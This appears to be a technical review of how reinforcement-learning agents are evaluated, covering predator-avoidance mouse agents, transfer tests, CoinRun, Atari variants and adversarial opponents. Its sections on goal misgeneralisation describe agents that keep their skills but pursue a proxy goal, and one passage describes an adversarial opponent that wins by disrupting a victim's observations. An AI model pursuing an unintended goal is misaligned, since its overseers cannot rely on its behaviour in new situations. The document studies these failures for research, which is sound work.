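Han and colleagues tried to make the agent behave more like a mouse by changing how it learns from danger. TD-MPC2 stores past experiences and samples from them during training. The first change, the Trauma-Inspired Safety Buffer, multiplies negative rewards by 200 whenever the agent samples them, so a puff counts as −200 instead of −1. Smaller multipliers had limited effects, and larger ones slowed training without much benefit. In short experiments, the researchers also fixed the share of negative experiences in each training batch, and 50 percent worked best. Their longer experiments relied mainly on the multiplier.

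With the larger penalty, the agent took more varied paths and followed the walls more, but it still rarely waited at the entrance. The researchers therefore added a penalty for states where the outcome depends heavily on the choice of action. The agent estimates an action value $Q(s,a)$, the return it can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows its policy afterwards. Training normally moves this estimate towards the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. The modified target is

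$$y_t = r_t + \gamma\, Q(s', a') - \gamma\,\alpha\, V(s')$$

Here $s'$ is the next state, $a'$ is the action the policy picks there, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. $V(s')$ is the variance of the action values in $s'$ across 400 actions sampled evenly from the agent's possible actions. Five networks estimate each value, so the variance also rises when the networks disagree.

The penalty depends strongly on the multiplier. In a simplified example, suppose 1 percent of the possible actions in some state lead to capture and the rest lead to the goal. With rewards of 1 and −1, the variance is 0.04, and an $\alpha$ of 0.1 gives a penalty of 0.004. When capture counts as −200, the variance is about 400 and the penalty is 40, which is forty times the reward for reaching the goal. The agent therefore has a strong reason to avoid places where a mistake would be fatal, even if it would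 never make that mistake. Han and colleagues capped the variance at 1,000 to keep training stable.

| | Mice | Original agent | Changed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 86% | about 80% | not reported |
| Overlap with mice | | 20.9% | 86.1% |
| Trajectories with waiting | 27.7% | 0% | 32.4% |
| Average episode length, in steps | 14.04 | 7.09 | 13.89 |

An overlap of 86.1 percent implies that the changed agent visited at least two-thirds of the arena, about three times as much as the original. It still used the centre more than mice do and, unlike them, did not tend to stay close to the wall for a whole crossing.

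Han and colleagues write that values of $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.2 best balanced caution and completing the task, but they don't say how often the changed agent reached the goal or how often the predator caught it, which is a serious gap. The agent may have survived more often because it waited, or it may have spent twice as long in the arena for no benefit. Since an agent can survive by hiding, they would need to report separate figures for capture, success and running out of time.

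The episode lengths are not useful evidence here, because the comparison includes only episodes of 5 to 50 steps, although an episode can last 300. This filter removes very early captures and long periods of hiding, which are the failures that a change in caution is likely to affect. The appendix gives a different average for the changed agent, 14.25 steps, but the difference is too small to matter.

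Another problem with the overlap figure is that the data for the changed agent combine two agents, trained with $\alpha$ at 0.1 and 0.2, and pooling separate training runs can inflate coverage. Training was also unstable, and cautious behaviour appeared only under certain settings. For these reasons, Han and colleagues describe the method as a proof of concept.

They also tested SMiRL, a more general approach meant to make agents prefer predictable states. Agents trained with it took slightly more varied paths but showed no real caution. The researchers suggest that penalising every surprise also discourages useful changes, such as moving from danger to safety. However, the paper's formula adds surprise to the reward instead of subtracting it. The comparison is still valid if this is only a misprint, but if the code did the same, the agent was learning to seek surprise.

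### A language model in control

Han and colleagues also let GPT-4o, a large language model released by OpenAI in 2024, control the simulated mouse. At each step, the model received a picture of the arena and a written description of the task, and returned one move with a one-line explanation. Like the other agents, it could see the predator only when no obstacle blocked its view.

GPT-4o usually headed straight into the arena, even when it explained that it was moving "cautiously towards the goal". It took evasive action once the predator appeared, but didn't wait at the entrance as mice do. The researchers suggest that the model's picture of the world may not match that of animals with respect to anxiety and fear.

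This is a lot to conclude from a small test. High costs limited the number of trials, and the paper reports no success rate. The prompt put the goal first and required exactly one small step each time, leaving out that the agent could stay still. It also included an example answer that explained a move as heading towards the goal while keeping away from the predator, so the model may have taken its cautious wording from there. The prompt didn't include the penalty for a puff, and the model had no way to learn from receiving one. Repeating the test with an explicit option to wait would show whether the model was bold or just following the format.

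### Was the original agent reckless?

The agent's direct route, which Han and colleagues interpret as a "lack of self-preservation instinct", fits its task, which was to maximise a return in which a puff of air subtracts exactly as much as reaching the goal adds. They gave the two equal weight because a drink of water and a puff of air are both fairly mild. With these rewards, crossing the arena is better than hiding as long as the chance of capture is below about 50 percent. An agent that succeeds four times in five is well within that limit.

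The discount factor was 0.995, so waiting seven steps before crossing reduces the value of whatever follows by only about 3.5 percent. If the direct route takes seven steps and succeeds 80 percent of the time, and every failure is a capture halfway across, the wait would be worthwhile if it raised the success rate to just over 81 percent.

If waiting helps much against this predator, the original agent failed to maximise its own return, and better training should have taught it to wait. If waiting helps by less than about one percentage point, going straight for the goal was correct. Three algorithms converged on direct routes, which favours the second explanation, but all three could have missed a better strategy. The mice's higher success rate doesn't show that waiting helps, because they differed from the agents in many other ways. A direct test would be to make the trained agent wait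 at the entrance for various times and measure how often it then succeeds.

The agent may also have had less to gain from waiting than a mouse would. As Han and colleagues describe it, TD-MPC2 plans from its current observation and has no recurrent memory. A mouse can peek at the robot, go back behind an obstacle and choose a route that avoids where the robot was. An agent can't do this if it loses the robot's position once the robot is out of sight. It would be fairer to give the agent a memory before concluding that it doesn't value information.

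Speed could matter as well. The original agent averaged 7.09 steps, or 1.8 seconds, so if it ran the full width of the arena, its average speed was at least 1.3 metres per second. Lai and colleagues measured 0.68 metres per second for mice with the robot present. If the simulated mouse could really run that much faster, it had less need for caution. However, Han and colleagues say they matched the simulated speeds to those of the real animals, and they estimate that a crossing without waiting takes 8 to 12 steps, which is hard to reconcile with an average of about seven. Some of the agent's episodes may have ended early in capture, which would lower the average.

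The two changes to training also give the agent a different task, rather than restoring a missing instinct in the original one. With capture at −200, an agent that could hide safely should cross only if its chance of capture is below about 0.5 percent. The mice failed in 14 percent of runs, so by that standard they should have stayed at the entrance. Their behaviour therefore suggests that a puff deterred them much less than it deterred the changed agent, even though both covered similar parts of the arena.

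This doesn't mean a mouse values a drink and a puff equally. Each crossing earned a mouse about 4 microlitres of water, so at 27 crossings per session it got roughly 110 microlitres with the robot present, compared with 230 after the robot was removed. The mice gave up about half the water they might have had, although some of the increase after the removal probably came from practice. Unlike the mice, the simulated agent had no session time limit, and it lost only half a percent of its reward for each step of delay. A better model of the mouse would estimate the penalty for a puff from choices like these instead of setting it to 1 or 200.

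Mice also come to the arena with habits they didn't learn there. They ran along the walls after the robot had gone, which suggests that wall-following is a general habit rather than a response to the robot. Han and colleagues attribute the remaining difference in wall-following to rodents' innate tendencies. Training an agent from random weights should not produce these tendencies unless they help it earn reward. If they don't help, copying them makes the agent more like a mouse but no better at avoiding predators.

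Overlap is a weak measure of how closely an agent's behavior resembles the mice's, because it ignores frequency and timing. An agent could cross the arena at full speed by a different route each time and produce a map that closely matches the mice's, without ever waiting or reacting to the predator. The figures for waiting and episode length are better evidence because they show that the changed agent's timing also moved closer to the mice's. The KL divergence from the policy that imitates the mice would have tested the resemblance more thoroughly, but Han and colleagues report it only for the original agent.

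### How the pursuer affects the score

A survival rate depends on both the agent and its pursuer. In the two-corridor maze, policy A always goes left, policy B chooses a corridor at random, and a third policy looks for the predator and takes the other corridor if it sees the predator. The survival rates of all three depend on which predator they face.

| Predator | A | B | Looks first |
|---|---|---|---|
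| Waits on the right, in plain view | 100% | 50% | 100% |
| Waits in a random corridor, in plain view | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Waits in a random corridor, out of view | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Sees which way the agent goes and is fast enough to cut it off | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The policies are the same in all four rows. With the first predator, A appears as capable as the policy that looks first, and results with the last two predators don't show which policy is more careful.

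The real robot's speed is an important limitation for the same reason. It moves at 24 centimetres per second, about a third of the mouse's speed, so it covers about 83 centimetres while a mouse runs 234 centimetres straight across the arena. A robot as fast as the mouse could reach much more of the arena in that time, which would make a direct crossing far more dangerous. Baiting also depends on this difference, because the mouse has to outrun the robot after luring it close. Lai and colleagues note that many natural predators are faster than their robot, and that faster versions in earlier tests tended to provoke simpler reactions such as running along the walls.

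The robot sees in every direction, so a mouse can't sneak up behind it, and it sees a motionless mouse as easily as a moving one. Freezing, a common defence in nature, is therefore useless in the open, though it would save mice more often if the robot detected only movement. But the robot waits half a second before reacting to a glimpse of a mouse near an obstacle, which makes peeking safer than it would be against a predator that reacted faster.

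The distance that counts as capture also varies. The robot fires at 32 centimetres in Lai and colleagues' experiments, but Espinosa and colleagues count a capture at 27.5 centimetres. Han and colleagues give their limit as 27.5 centimetres or 0.1 arena widths, although 0.1 of this arena's width is 23.4 centimetres. A mouse that passes 30 centimetres from the robot would get a puff in the first study but count as a survivor in the other two. Passes at 33 centimetres and two metres count equally towards a survival rate, so it would help to report the closest distance in each episode too.

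A more realistic pursuer might also produce different behaviour. The review *Robotic animals as new tools in rodent neuroscience research* describes experiments in which mice avoided and froze significantly less with a dummy rat than with a live, anaesthetised one. Lai and colleagues argue that a mouse has no reason to treat an unknown pursuer as anything but a predator. But one mouse climbed onto the robot when its puffs were off, which suggests that being chased isn't enough by itself to make a mouse treat the pursuer as a predator.

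The robot's most important limitation may be its pursuit rule. It drives to where the mouse was last seen, without predicting where the mouse will go next, and never waits beside the water. A good survival rate could therefore come from general skill at avoiding predators or from a trick that works only on this robot. Zhang and colleagues later used the simulated arena to compare training methods, and Simmons-Edler and colleagues put predators in ForageWorld, so the same question applies to their results. Researchers can partly answer it by testing a trained agent against predators that follow different fixed rules, such as guarding the goal, and reporting each survival rate separately. Predators that learn are a harder test because they can change tactics once an agent's trick starts to work.

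## Performance in changed environments

Introducing a new kind of predator into an agent's environment is one example of a transfer test. To interpret the result, a reader needs to know what changed in the environment and the highest score possible after the change.

### What a test can change

*A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) sorts environmental changes by whether they affect the starting state, the dynamics, the observations or the reward. A slightly different list is more useful for finding out what a trained policy relies on.

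| What changes | Example | What a failure can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | A wall closes the left corridor | The policy depends on a memorised route |
| Physical dynamics | The floor becomes slippery | The policy depends on its movements having their usual effects |
| Appearance | The walls change colour | The policy depends on irrelevant visual details |
| Link between a cue and the goal | The water is no longer in the corner | The policy heads for the corner, not the water |
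| Fixed behaviour of other agents | The predator guards the goal instead of chasing | The policy depends on one predator's habits |

Zhang and colleagues change the layout by moving their simulated mice to an unfamiliar maze. *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025) changes physical properties such as gravity and friction and keeps the reward fixed. Kirk and colleagues point out that the behaviour of other agents can count mathematically as part of the dynamics, but a policy that copes with a slippery floor may still depend on a quirk in its predator's behaviour.

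The categories overlap because moving the water changes the layout and also breaks the water's link with the corner. An experimenter can separate the two effects by first rearranging the walls with the water still in the corner, and then moving only the water.

A test can also combine familiar conditions in a new way. For example, an agent trained only with slow predators in cluttered arenas and fast predators in open ones can be tested with a fast predator in a cluttered arena. The agent has encountered both features, but never together. This is usually a milder test than using a predator faster than any in training.

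Researchers have studied some changes much more than others. Of the 55 environments that Kirk and colleagues catalogued, 42 could vary the starting state and 29 the observations, but only 19 could vary the dynamics. Rearranging or repainting objects is easier than building a simulator with adjustable physics.

### How to score the result

Let $J_0(\pi)$ be a policy's score in the training environment and $J_e(\pi)$ its score in a changed environment $e$. The score can be a return or a success rate. The simplest measure is the drop:

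$$\text{Drop} = J_0(\pi) - J_e(\pi)$$

A policy that acts at random may have a drop of zero because it is equally bad in both places. The new environment may also be harder or easier than the old one. To allow for that, researchers need a reference policy $\pi_e$, trained in the changed environment, which shows roughly what score is attainable there. They can then calculate the shortfall, or the share of the attainable score that the policy achieves:

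$$\text{Shortfall} = J_e(\pi_e) - J_e(\pi), \qquad \text{Share} = \frac{J_e(\pi)}{J_e(\pi_e)}$$

Suppose that a policy succeeds in 80 percent of episodes in its training maze, and researchers then test it in two others.

| | Maze 1 | Maze 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate before the change | 80% | 80% |
| Success rate after the change | 70% | 75% |
| Attainable success rate | 72% | 95% |
| Drop, in percentage points | 10 | 5 |
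| Shortfall, in percentage points | 2 | 20 |
| Share of the attainable score | 97% | 79% |

The policy's performance dropped more in Maze 1, even though it did almost as well there as any policy could. In Maze 2, it failed in a quarter of episodes, while a well-adapted policy would fail in only one in twenty.

The share can still flatter a policy if success comes easily. If an agent moving at random would reach the goal 60 percent of the time in Maze 2, subtracting 60 from both scores leaves 15 out of a possible 35, or 43 percent. Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, make this correction for altered Atari games. With $R_0$ and $R_e$ as the random agent's scores, their measure of performance change is

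$$\text{PC} = \frac{(J_e - R_e) - (J_0 - R_0)}{|J_0 - R_0|}$$

A value of −100 percent means that the agent does no better than chance in the altered game. The formula has no reference policy, so it can't show how much of a loss was avoidable. *HackAtari* (2024), an earlier paper on the same altered games, provides some of the missing evidence by reporting results for agents trained directly in several of them. A policy trained this way gives only a lower bound on attainable performance, since its training may have gone badly, so it is sensible to train several and use the best.

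A reference policy trained in one changed environment can set an unfair standard for a policy that must work in several. Suppose a maze has two corridors to the goal and a wall closes one of them, each equally often. The agent cannot see the wall from the entrance and cannot turn back. A policy trained with the left corridor closed goes right and always reaches the goal in that maze. No single policy can do that in both mazes, because any rule for choosing a corridor succeeds half the time on average. A fairer reference is a policy trained on both mazes with no information about which corridor is closed.

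When a test covers a set $E$ of changes, researchers can report the worst case as either the lowest score or the largest shortfall:

$$\min_{e \in E} J_e(\pi) \qquad \text{or} \qquad \max_{e \in E}\left[J_e(\pi_e) - J_e(\pi)\right]$$

Across the four versions of the two-corridor maze, the lowest success rate is 50 percent for policy B and 0 for A and C. If the set also included a maze with both corridors closed, all three would have a lowest rate of 0, and this measure would no longer separate them. The largest shortfall would still separate them, because no policy can score above 0 in the closed maze, so every policy's shortfall there is 0.

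The lowest success rate measured across several environments tends to underestimate a policy's true worst case, because each measurement is noisy. If a policy truly succeeds 80 percent of the time in each of 20 mazes, and researchers run 30 episodes in each, the lowest rate they observe will average about 66 percent. Running new episodes in the lowest-scoring mazes gives a fairer estimate.

The last measure is the speed of recovery, or how many steps of further training the policy needs to reach a chosen fraction $\rho$ of the reference score:

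$$T_\rho(\pi) = \min\{t : J_e(\pi_t) \ge \rho\, J_e(\pi_e)\}$$

Here $\pi_t$ is the policy after $t$ more training steps. If it reaches 90 percent of the reference score after 200,000 steps and a new network needs a million, the earlier training saved 80 percent of the steps. The comparison requires the same learning algorithm and settings for both. It is of little use when the first failure does the most harm.

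### CoinRun and memorised levels

Until the late 2010s, researchers commonly tested reinforcement-learning agents in the same environments used for training. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues (2018), in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, showed how much this could hide. They built CoinRun, a simple platform game in which a character starts at the far left and must avoid obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. A program generates each level from a random seed, so the researchers could train agents on some levels and test them on others. CoinRun allowed no further training at test time, whereas an earlier benchmark based on *Sonic the Hedgehog* had allowed a million steps.

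The table shows the percentage of levels solved by a small network and a larger one, averaged over five training runs.

| Training levels | Small network, training | Small network, new levels | Larger network, training | Larger network, new levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 99.5 | 66.8 | 99.4 | 66.6 |
| 500 | 97.9 | 70.5 | 99.2 | 80.3 |
| 4,000 | 90.2 | 78.4 | 97.7 | 95.9 |
| 16,000 | 89.2 | 87.6 | 98.0 | 97.8 |
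| Unlimited | 90.9 | 90.0 | 98.1 | 98.3 |

The small-network agent trained on a hundred levels had the best training score and the worst score on new levels. Because it had mostly memorised its training levels, anyone choosing between the small-network agents by their reward curves would have picked the one that performed worst on new levels.

A small drop can look like nearly perfect transfer even when a network scores well below what is attainable, so the drop should be reported with a reference score. In the bottom row, with unlimited levels, the small network's drop is less than one point. The larger network solves 98.3 percent of new levels, which puts the small network at least eight points below what is attainable.

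Cobbe and colleagues found the same problem in agents with recurrent networks, which they tested on randomly generated mazes. After training on 1,000 mazes, the agents solved 92 percent of those mazes and 68 percent of new ones. The gap closed only when the agents trained on around 128,000 mazes.

### Agents that kept their skill and missed the goal

In CoinRun, the coin was at the far right of every level, including new ones. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on levels like these and then tested them with the coin in random places. The agents still got past the obstacles, but they generally ran past the coin to the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation, meaning that the agent keeps its skills in the new environment but acts as if it had a different goal.

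During training, running to the end and going for the coin earned the same reward. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls such a situation goal-environment ambiguity. Adding more levels of the same kind can't resolve it, because both goals lead to the same behaviour in all of them.

In one maze, a mouse that had always found cheese in the upper right corner kept running there after the cheese had moved. In another maze, agents needed keys to open chests and earned reward only for opening chests. They trained with twice as many chests as keys, so every key was valuable. When the researchers reversed the ratio, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys before opening the last chests, although half of the keys were useless.

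Placing the coin at random in just 2 percent of CoinRun's training levels greatly reduced the problem. In the cheese maze, where training let the cheese appear anywhere in a region near the corner, the agent relied on location until that region was quite large.

The CoinRun agent could have learned either to go right or to go to the wall at the end. To test which, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent reached it 114 times and continued through it every time, which supports the first explanation. But the critic, the part of the network that predicts future reward during training, gave its highest values just before the wall. Two parts of one network, trained together on the same reward, had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin.

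Even the agents that had only ever seen the coin at the end of a level didn't ignore it completely. They missed it less often than an agent would if the coin were invisible, so "go right" is a good but incomplete summary of their behaviour.

Langosco and colleagues also proposed a formal way to tell a wrong goal from a loss of skill. It asks which of two explanations makes the agent's trajectory $\tau$ more probable:

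$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) = \sum_{R} p(\tau \mid R)\,\eta(R), \qquad p_{\text{dev}}(\tau) = \sum_{d} p(\tau \mid d)\,\eta(d)$$

The first sum is the probability of the trajectory if the agent is trying to earn some reward $R$, such as reaching a particular square. The second is its probability if the agent is following a simple reflex rule $d$, such as turning left at every wall. The weights $\eta$ represent how plausible each reward or rule is in advance. Under this definition, the failure is goal misgeneralisation if the agent earns little reward but the first probability is higher.

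In a 20-by-20 grid, the method gave a probability of 0.9999 that a path to the wrong square was goal-directed, compared with 0.07 for a path that began with random wandering. This is a limited test, because the researchers wrote the paths themselves instead of taking them from trained agents. They acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes impractical in large environments.

### Training on the levels that expose a wrong goal

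Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, use the worst-case shortfall as a goal for training. Their term for the shortfall is regret, measured against the best possible policy for each level $\theta$. Ordinary training maximises the average return over randomly drawn levels. Minimax-regret training instead looks for the policy

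$$\arg\min_{\pi}\ \max_{\theta}\ \left[J_\theta(\pi^*_\theta) - J_\theta(\pi)\right]$$

where $\pi^*_\theta$ is the best policy for that level.

Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99 percent of mazes. A mouse that always runs to the corner loses at most 1 percent of the average return, so ordinary training may end with this policy. But an adversary that picks mazes with high regret will keep choosing ones where the cheese is elsewhere, and the mouse loses nearly all of the return in those mazes. The mouse can lower its regret only by learning to find the cheese.

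Ordinary training can provably end with the wrong goal if the levels that would reveal the error are rare enough. But a policy whose worst-case regret is within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible is also within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on any mixture of the available levels. When an agent can't see the whole level, the guarantee has to allow for some unavoidable regret, since an agent can't, for example, always pick the open corridor without seeing which one is open.

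In three small grid worlds, policies from ordinary training learned the wrong goal unless revealing levels made up about 10 percent of the training levels in two of the worlds and about 1 percent in the third. Regret-based methods did better in most cases. The strongest one made new levels by editing existing ones and calculated the best possible return exactly. It remained robust in all three worlds even when only one training level in 100,000 was revealing.

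That exact calculation is rarely possible outside small worlds. A more practical version estimated the best possible return on a level as the highest return the agent had achieved there. In a world with keys and chests, agents seldom achieved a high return on the revealing levels by chance, so the estimate was too low and those levels appeared to offer little room for improvement. With this estimate, the level-editing method did worse than ordinary training. A weak reference policy would likewise make a large shortfall look small to a tester.

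The approach also requires that revealing levels exist or that an adversary can create them, and that the reward is correct in those levels. It therefore doesn't protect against a change that nobody included in the space of levels.

### Predicting which goal an agent will follow

If developers can't cover every ambiguity in training, they would like to know how an agent will resolve the ones they miss. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find an object of a particular colour and shape in small mazes, then trained most of them on another object. They then placed each agent in mazes containing two objects, using 276 pairs, and recorded which object it reached first in 100 episodes per pair.

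An agent's choices could have been erratic, since its training had never involved such pairs. To find out, Brown and Young gave each object $A$ a score $v_A$ and modelled the choice as

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v_A - v_B)}}$$

The agent should choose an object 73 percent of the time over one that scores one point lower, and 88 percent of the time over one that scores two points lower. Scores fitted to three-quarters of the pairs correctly predicted which object the agent chose more often in 89.7 percent of the remaining pairs, so the agents' preferences were fairly consistent.

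Brown and Young found that shape usually influenced an agent's choice of object more than colour did. Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite in an agent trained to find a yellow line, which chose a yellow gem over a red line 89 percent of the time. The two studies used different objects and networks, and either difference could explain the disagreement. Langosco and colleagues tested only one pair of objects, which is too few to establish a general rule. Brown and Young tested many more, but they trained each agent only once and in one kind of maze.

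Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second, even for features that the second object didn't have. Two agents equally good at their current task may therefore pursue different things in a new maze because of what they learned earlier. A small model of how preferences develop, fitted only to agents with one stage of training, predicted the choices of agents with two. Such a model could help testers decide which changes to try first.

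### Failing at easier games

A drop in performance is hard to interpret if the new environment is harder. Blüml and colleagues avoided much of this problem by altering Atari games in ways that mostly make them easier for people, or at least no harder. In Pong, for example, the computer's paddle normally follows the ball. In the altered version, it stays still while the ball travels towards the agent. An agent trained with PPO went from winning by 18 points to losing by 15, apparently because it had been using the other paddle to work out where the ball was.

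The table gives more of that agent's scores.

| Game and change | Original | Changed |
|---|---|---|
| Boxing: the player's character turns red | 99 | −1 |
| Breakout: all the blocks turn red | 391 | 413 |
| Breakout: the paddle and ball turn red | 391 | 4 |
| Ms. Pac-Man: a different maze | 7,225 | 357 |
| Freeway: the cars stop | 31 | 8 |
| Freeway: the cars stop at the edge | 31 | 39 |

Small details of the change strongly affect the result. In Breakout, the agent would appear to tolerate new colours if a tester recoloured only the blocks, but not if the tester recoloured the ball.

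About 130 people also played one game each, first in its original form and then with a change. Their scores rose in 13 of 15 games. Even IMPALA, the most robust of the agents that played from raw images, lost more than half of its performance in 10 of the 15. The researchers chose these 15 changes partly because most agents did badly on them, so the comparison overstates how often agents fail where people succeed. People always played the changed game last, so practice may explain some of their improvement. The paper's title is also broader than its evidence, since each agent was a network trained on a single game, and such agents are a poor guide to what more general AI systems can do.

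The results of every transfer test depend on which changes to the environment the evaluator chooses. Evaluators can limit this influence by fixing the list of changes before they see any results, or by drawing changes at random from a stated range.

### The transfer tests in hide-and-seek

Transfer tests can also help measure improvement in games where agents train against each other. Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula*, trained teams of hiders and seekers in a simulated world with movable boxes and ramps. The hiders earned 1 at each step if all of them were out of sight and −1 otherwise, and the seekers earned the reverse. An average reward near zero could come from two clumsy teams or two expert ones, so the reward couldn't show whether the agents were improving in absolute terms.

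Hiders learned to build shelters from boxes, seekers learned to use ramps to get in, and hiders responded by locking the ramps away. To measure the underlying abilities, Baker and colleagues set five other tasks and compared the hide-and-seek agents with new networks and with agents pretrained with an exploration bonus. The agents trained further on each task, so the tasks mainly tested recovery speed and final performance rather than zero-shot performance.

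| Task | Result for the hide-and-seek agents |
|---|---|
| Lock a box and return to the start | Slightly better than both alternatives |
| Lock four boxes in an order the agent must discover | Slightly better than both |
| Move boxes to marked places | Slightly better than both |
| Count boxes that have gone behind a wall | Slightly worse than the exploring agents |
| Build a shelter around a cylinder | Same final reward as new networks, but slightly slower to learn |

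The last result is surprising, since the hiders had been building shelters for hundreds of millions of episodes. Baker and colleagues suggest that the agents could reuse what they had learned to perceive but not what they had learned to do, because their skills were too closely tied to the original game. Before each task, the researchers reset the final layer of the policy network, which turns its internal activity into actions. This may have contributed to the result by erasing part of the skill they hoped to find. They also did only six runs for moving boxes and three for every other task.

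### Finding the cause of a failure

A low score after a change could reflect a lack of skill, a failure of perception or the wrong goal. The altered Atari games probably include examples of all three. In Boxing, only a colour changed, so perception is the most likely cause. In Bank Heist, Blüml and colleagues added police cars that constantly chase the player, and all five agents tested scored 0, perhaps because they had never learned to escape a sustained chase. In Kangaroo, a mother is supposed to rescue her child but also earns points for punching monkeys. The PPO agent's score fell from 13,525 to 0 when the researchers removed the monkeys and other dangers, which would make sense if it had learned to fight instead of rescuing the child.

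Follow-up tests can narrow down why a policy fails in a changed environment. For example, a simulated mouse might stop reaching the water after researchers rearrange the maze's walls and move the water. If the mouse succeeds when they return the water to its old corner but keep the new walls, it can navigate the new maze, and the problem lies with the water's position. They could also place the water one step from the mouse in plain view. If the mouse walks away towards the old corner, a lack of navigational skill can't explain why.

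Failures of perception and differences in goals are harder to tell apart. A mouse that walks past the water may fail to recognise it there, or may recognise it and head for the corner anyway. In CoinRun, Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's predictions for 950 images with and without a visible coin and found no clear difference, so the coin had little effect on the predicted reward. The network could still have detected it.

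## Opponents trained to defeat a policy

Researchers can find a policy's weaknesses by freezing it and training a second agent to beat it, rather than choosing which changes to test themselves. The second agent is rewarded for finding the situations that the policy handles worst. A scripted pursuer such as the cellworld robot follows the same rule whatever its prey does, so the prey may never face those situations.

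In the two-corridor maze, suppose the predator picks a corridor before the agent sets off, and the agent can't see the predator. A scripted predator that picks at random catches each of policies A, B and C half the time. A predator that learns will soon wait on the left every time and catch A and C in every episode. It still catches B only half the time, because B chooses between the corridors with equal probability.

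Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) point out in *Adversarial Policies* that freezing the tested policy turns the two-player game into a single-agent problem. The frozen policy becomes part of the opponent's environment, so any standard single-agent algorithm can train the opponent.

### Exploitability

In a two-player zero-sum game, whatever one player wins the other loses. Let $J(\pi, \sigma)$ be the average score of policy $\pi$ against opponent $\sigma$, and let $v^*$ be the highest average score that any policy can guarantee against every opponent. The exploitability of $\pi$ is

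$$\text{expl}(\pi) = v^* - \min_{\sigma} J(\pi, \sigma)$$

The opponent that produces the minimum is called a best response. In the maze, where survival scores 1 and capture scores 0, $v^*$ is 0.5. Policies A and C have an exploitability of 0.5, and B has an exploitability of 0.

Rock-paper-scissors works the same way. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, so optimal play guarantees an average score of 0. Suppose a policy plays rock half the time, and paper and scissors a quarter of the time each.

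| Opponent | Policy wins | Policy loses | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each move equally often | 33% | 33% | 0 |
| Always rock | 25% | 25% | 0 |
| Always scissors | 50% | 25% | +0.25 |
| Always paper | 25% | 50% | −0.25 |

Always playing paper is the best response, so the exploitability is 0.25. A policy that always plays rock has an exploitability of 1. Both policies break even against the uniform player, so no number of games against that player would reveal a difference in their average scores.

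Some games favour one side. In Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, where players can't see each other's marks, the first player averages 0.67 under optimal play, so a second player who loses by that much may have made no mistakes. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, therefore average over both seats:

$$\text{expl}(\pi_1, \pi_2) = \frac{\max_{\pi_1'} J(\pi_1', \pi_2) - \min_{\pi_2'} J(\pi_1, \pi_2')}{2}$$

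Here $J$ is the first player's score. The game's built-in advantage appears in both terms and cancels. The result is zero only at a Nash equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing policy alone. Some papers report the sum without dividing by two, under the name NashConv.

Rudolph and colleagues can calculate exploitability exactly for five games, the largest of which has 27 million situations where a player might have to act. The calculation takes about 30 to 90 seconds. Go has around $10^{172}$ possible positions, too many for an exact calculation. For large games, *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) proposed training an opponent by reinforcement learning and search, and using its winnings as an estimate of exploitability. In small games, these estimates converged to the exact value.

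### Why the estimate is a lower bound

A trained opponent can't win more on average than the best response, but it can easily win less. Against the policy that favours rock, an opponent that learned to play 60 percent paper and 40 percent rock would win an average of 0.15 a game. One that learned to always play rock would average zero, and the policy would appear to have no weakness. An opponent that wins on average has found a real weakness, but when an opponent fails, the policy may be robust or the opponent's training may have gone badly.

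*Beyond Reasoning* (2025), a study of an agent for the bluffing game Liar's Poker, reports that trained opponents in the three-player game earned about 1.0 per round against an early version of the agent and about 0.25 against later ones. The agent probably improved, but the later versions may also have been harder for that particular training method to learn against.

Estimates are still useful for comparing policies if the same effort goes into training opponents against each one. In *NashDreamer*, Holeček and Lisý (2026) froze each trained policy and trained ten opponents against it from each seat, for 3,000 updates each. They kept the best result for each seat, measured over 100,000 games. In a 13-card version of the bidding game Goofspiel, opponents won a total of 0.36 over the two seats against policies from a standard method, and 0.17 against policies that had also practised in a learned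 model of the game. Games between the two methods' policies showed no difference in win rate.

Chance would not easily explain the gap in Goofspiel, although the results of individual training runs overlap between the two methods. Holeček and Lisý stress that these figures are comparable only at the same opponent budget. More training could raise both, possibly by different amounts.

### Humanoids that win by lying down

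Gleave and colleagues tested policies for simulated robots that other researchers had trained by self-play, in which agents learn by playing against copies or earlier versions of each other. In one game, a humanoid runner tries to cross a line while another humanoid tries to block it. The runner had trained for at least 680 million steps. Gleave and colleagues trained a new blocker against it for 20 million steps. This blocker could observe the runner's actions but not the weights of its network.

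The ordinary blocker stopped the runner in 47 percent of episodes, while the trained opponent stopped it in 86 percent. The trained opponent never stood up. It lay on the ground in a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

A blocker that moved at random and one that didn't move at all each won less than 1 percent of the time, so unfamiliar behavior alone wasn't enough to beat the runner. The researchers then hid the trained opponent by fixing its position in the runner's observations at a typical starting value. The blinded runner beat the trained opponent in 99 percent of episodes, but its losses to the ordinary blocker rose from 47 to 78 percent. The trained opponent was therefore winning by affecting what the runner observed, and those observations helped the runner against normal opponents.

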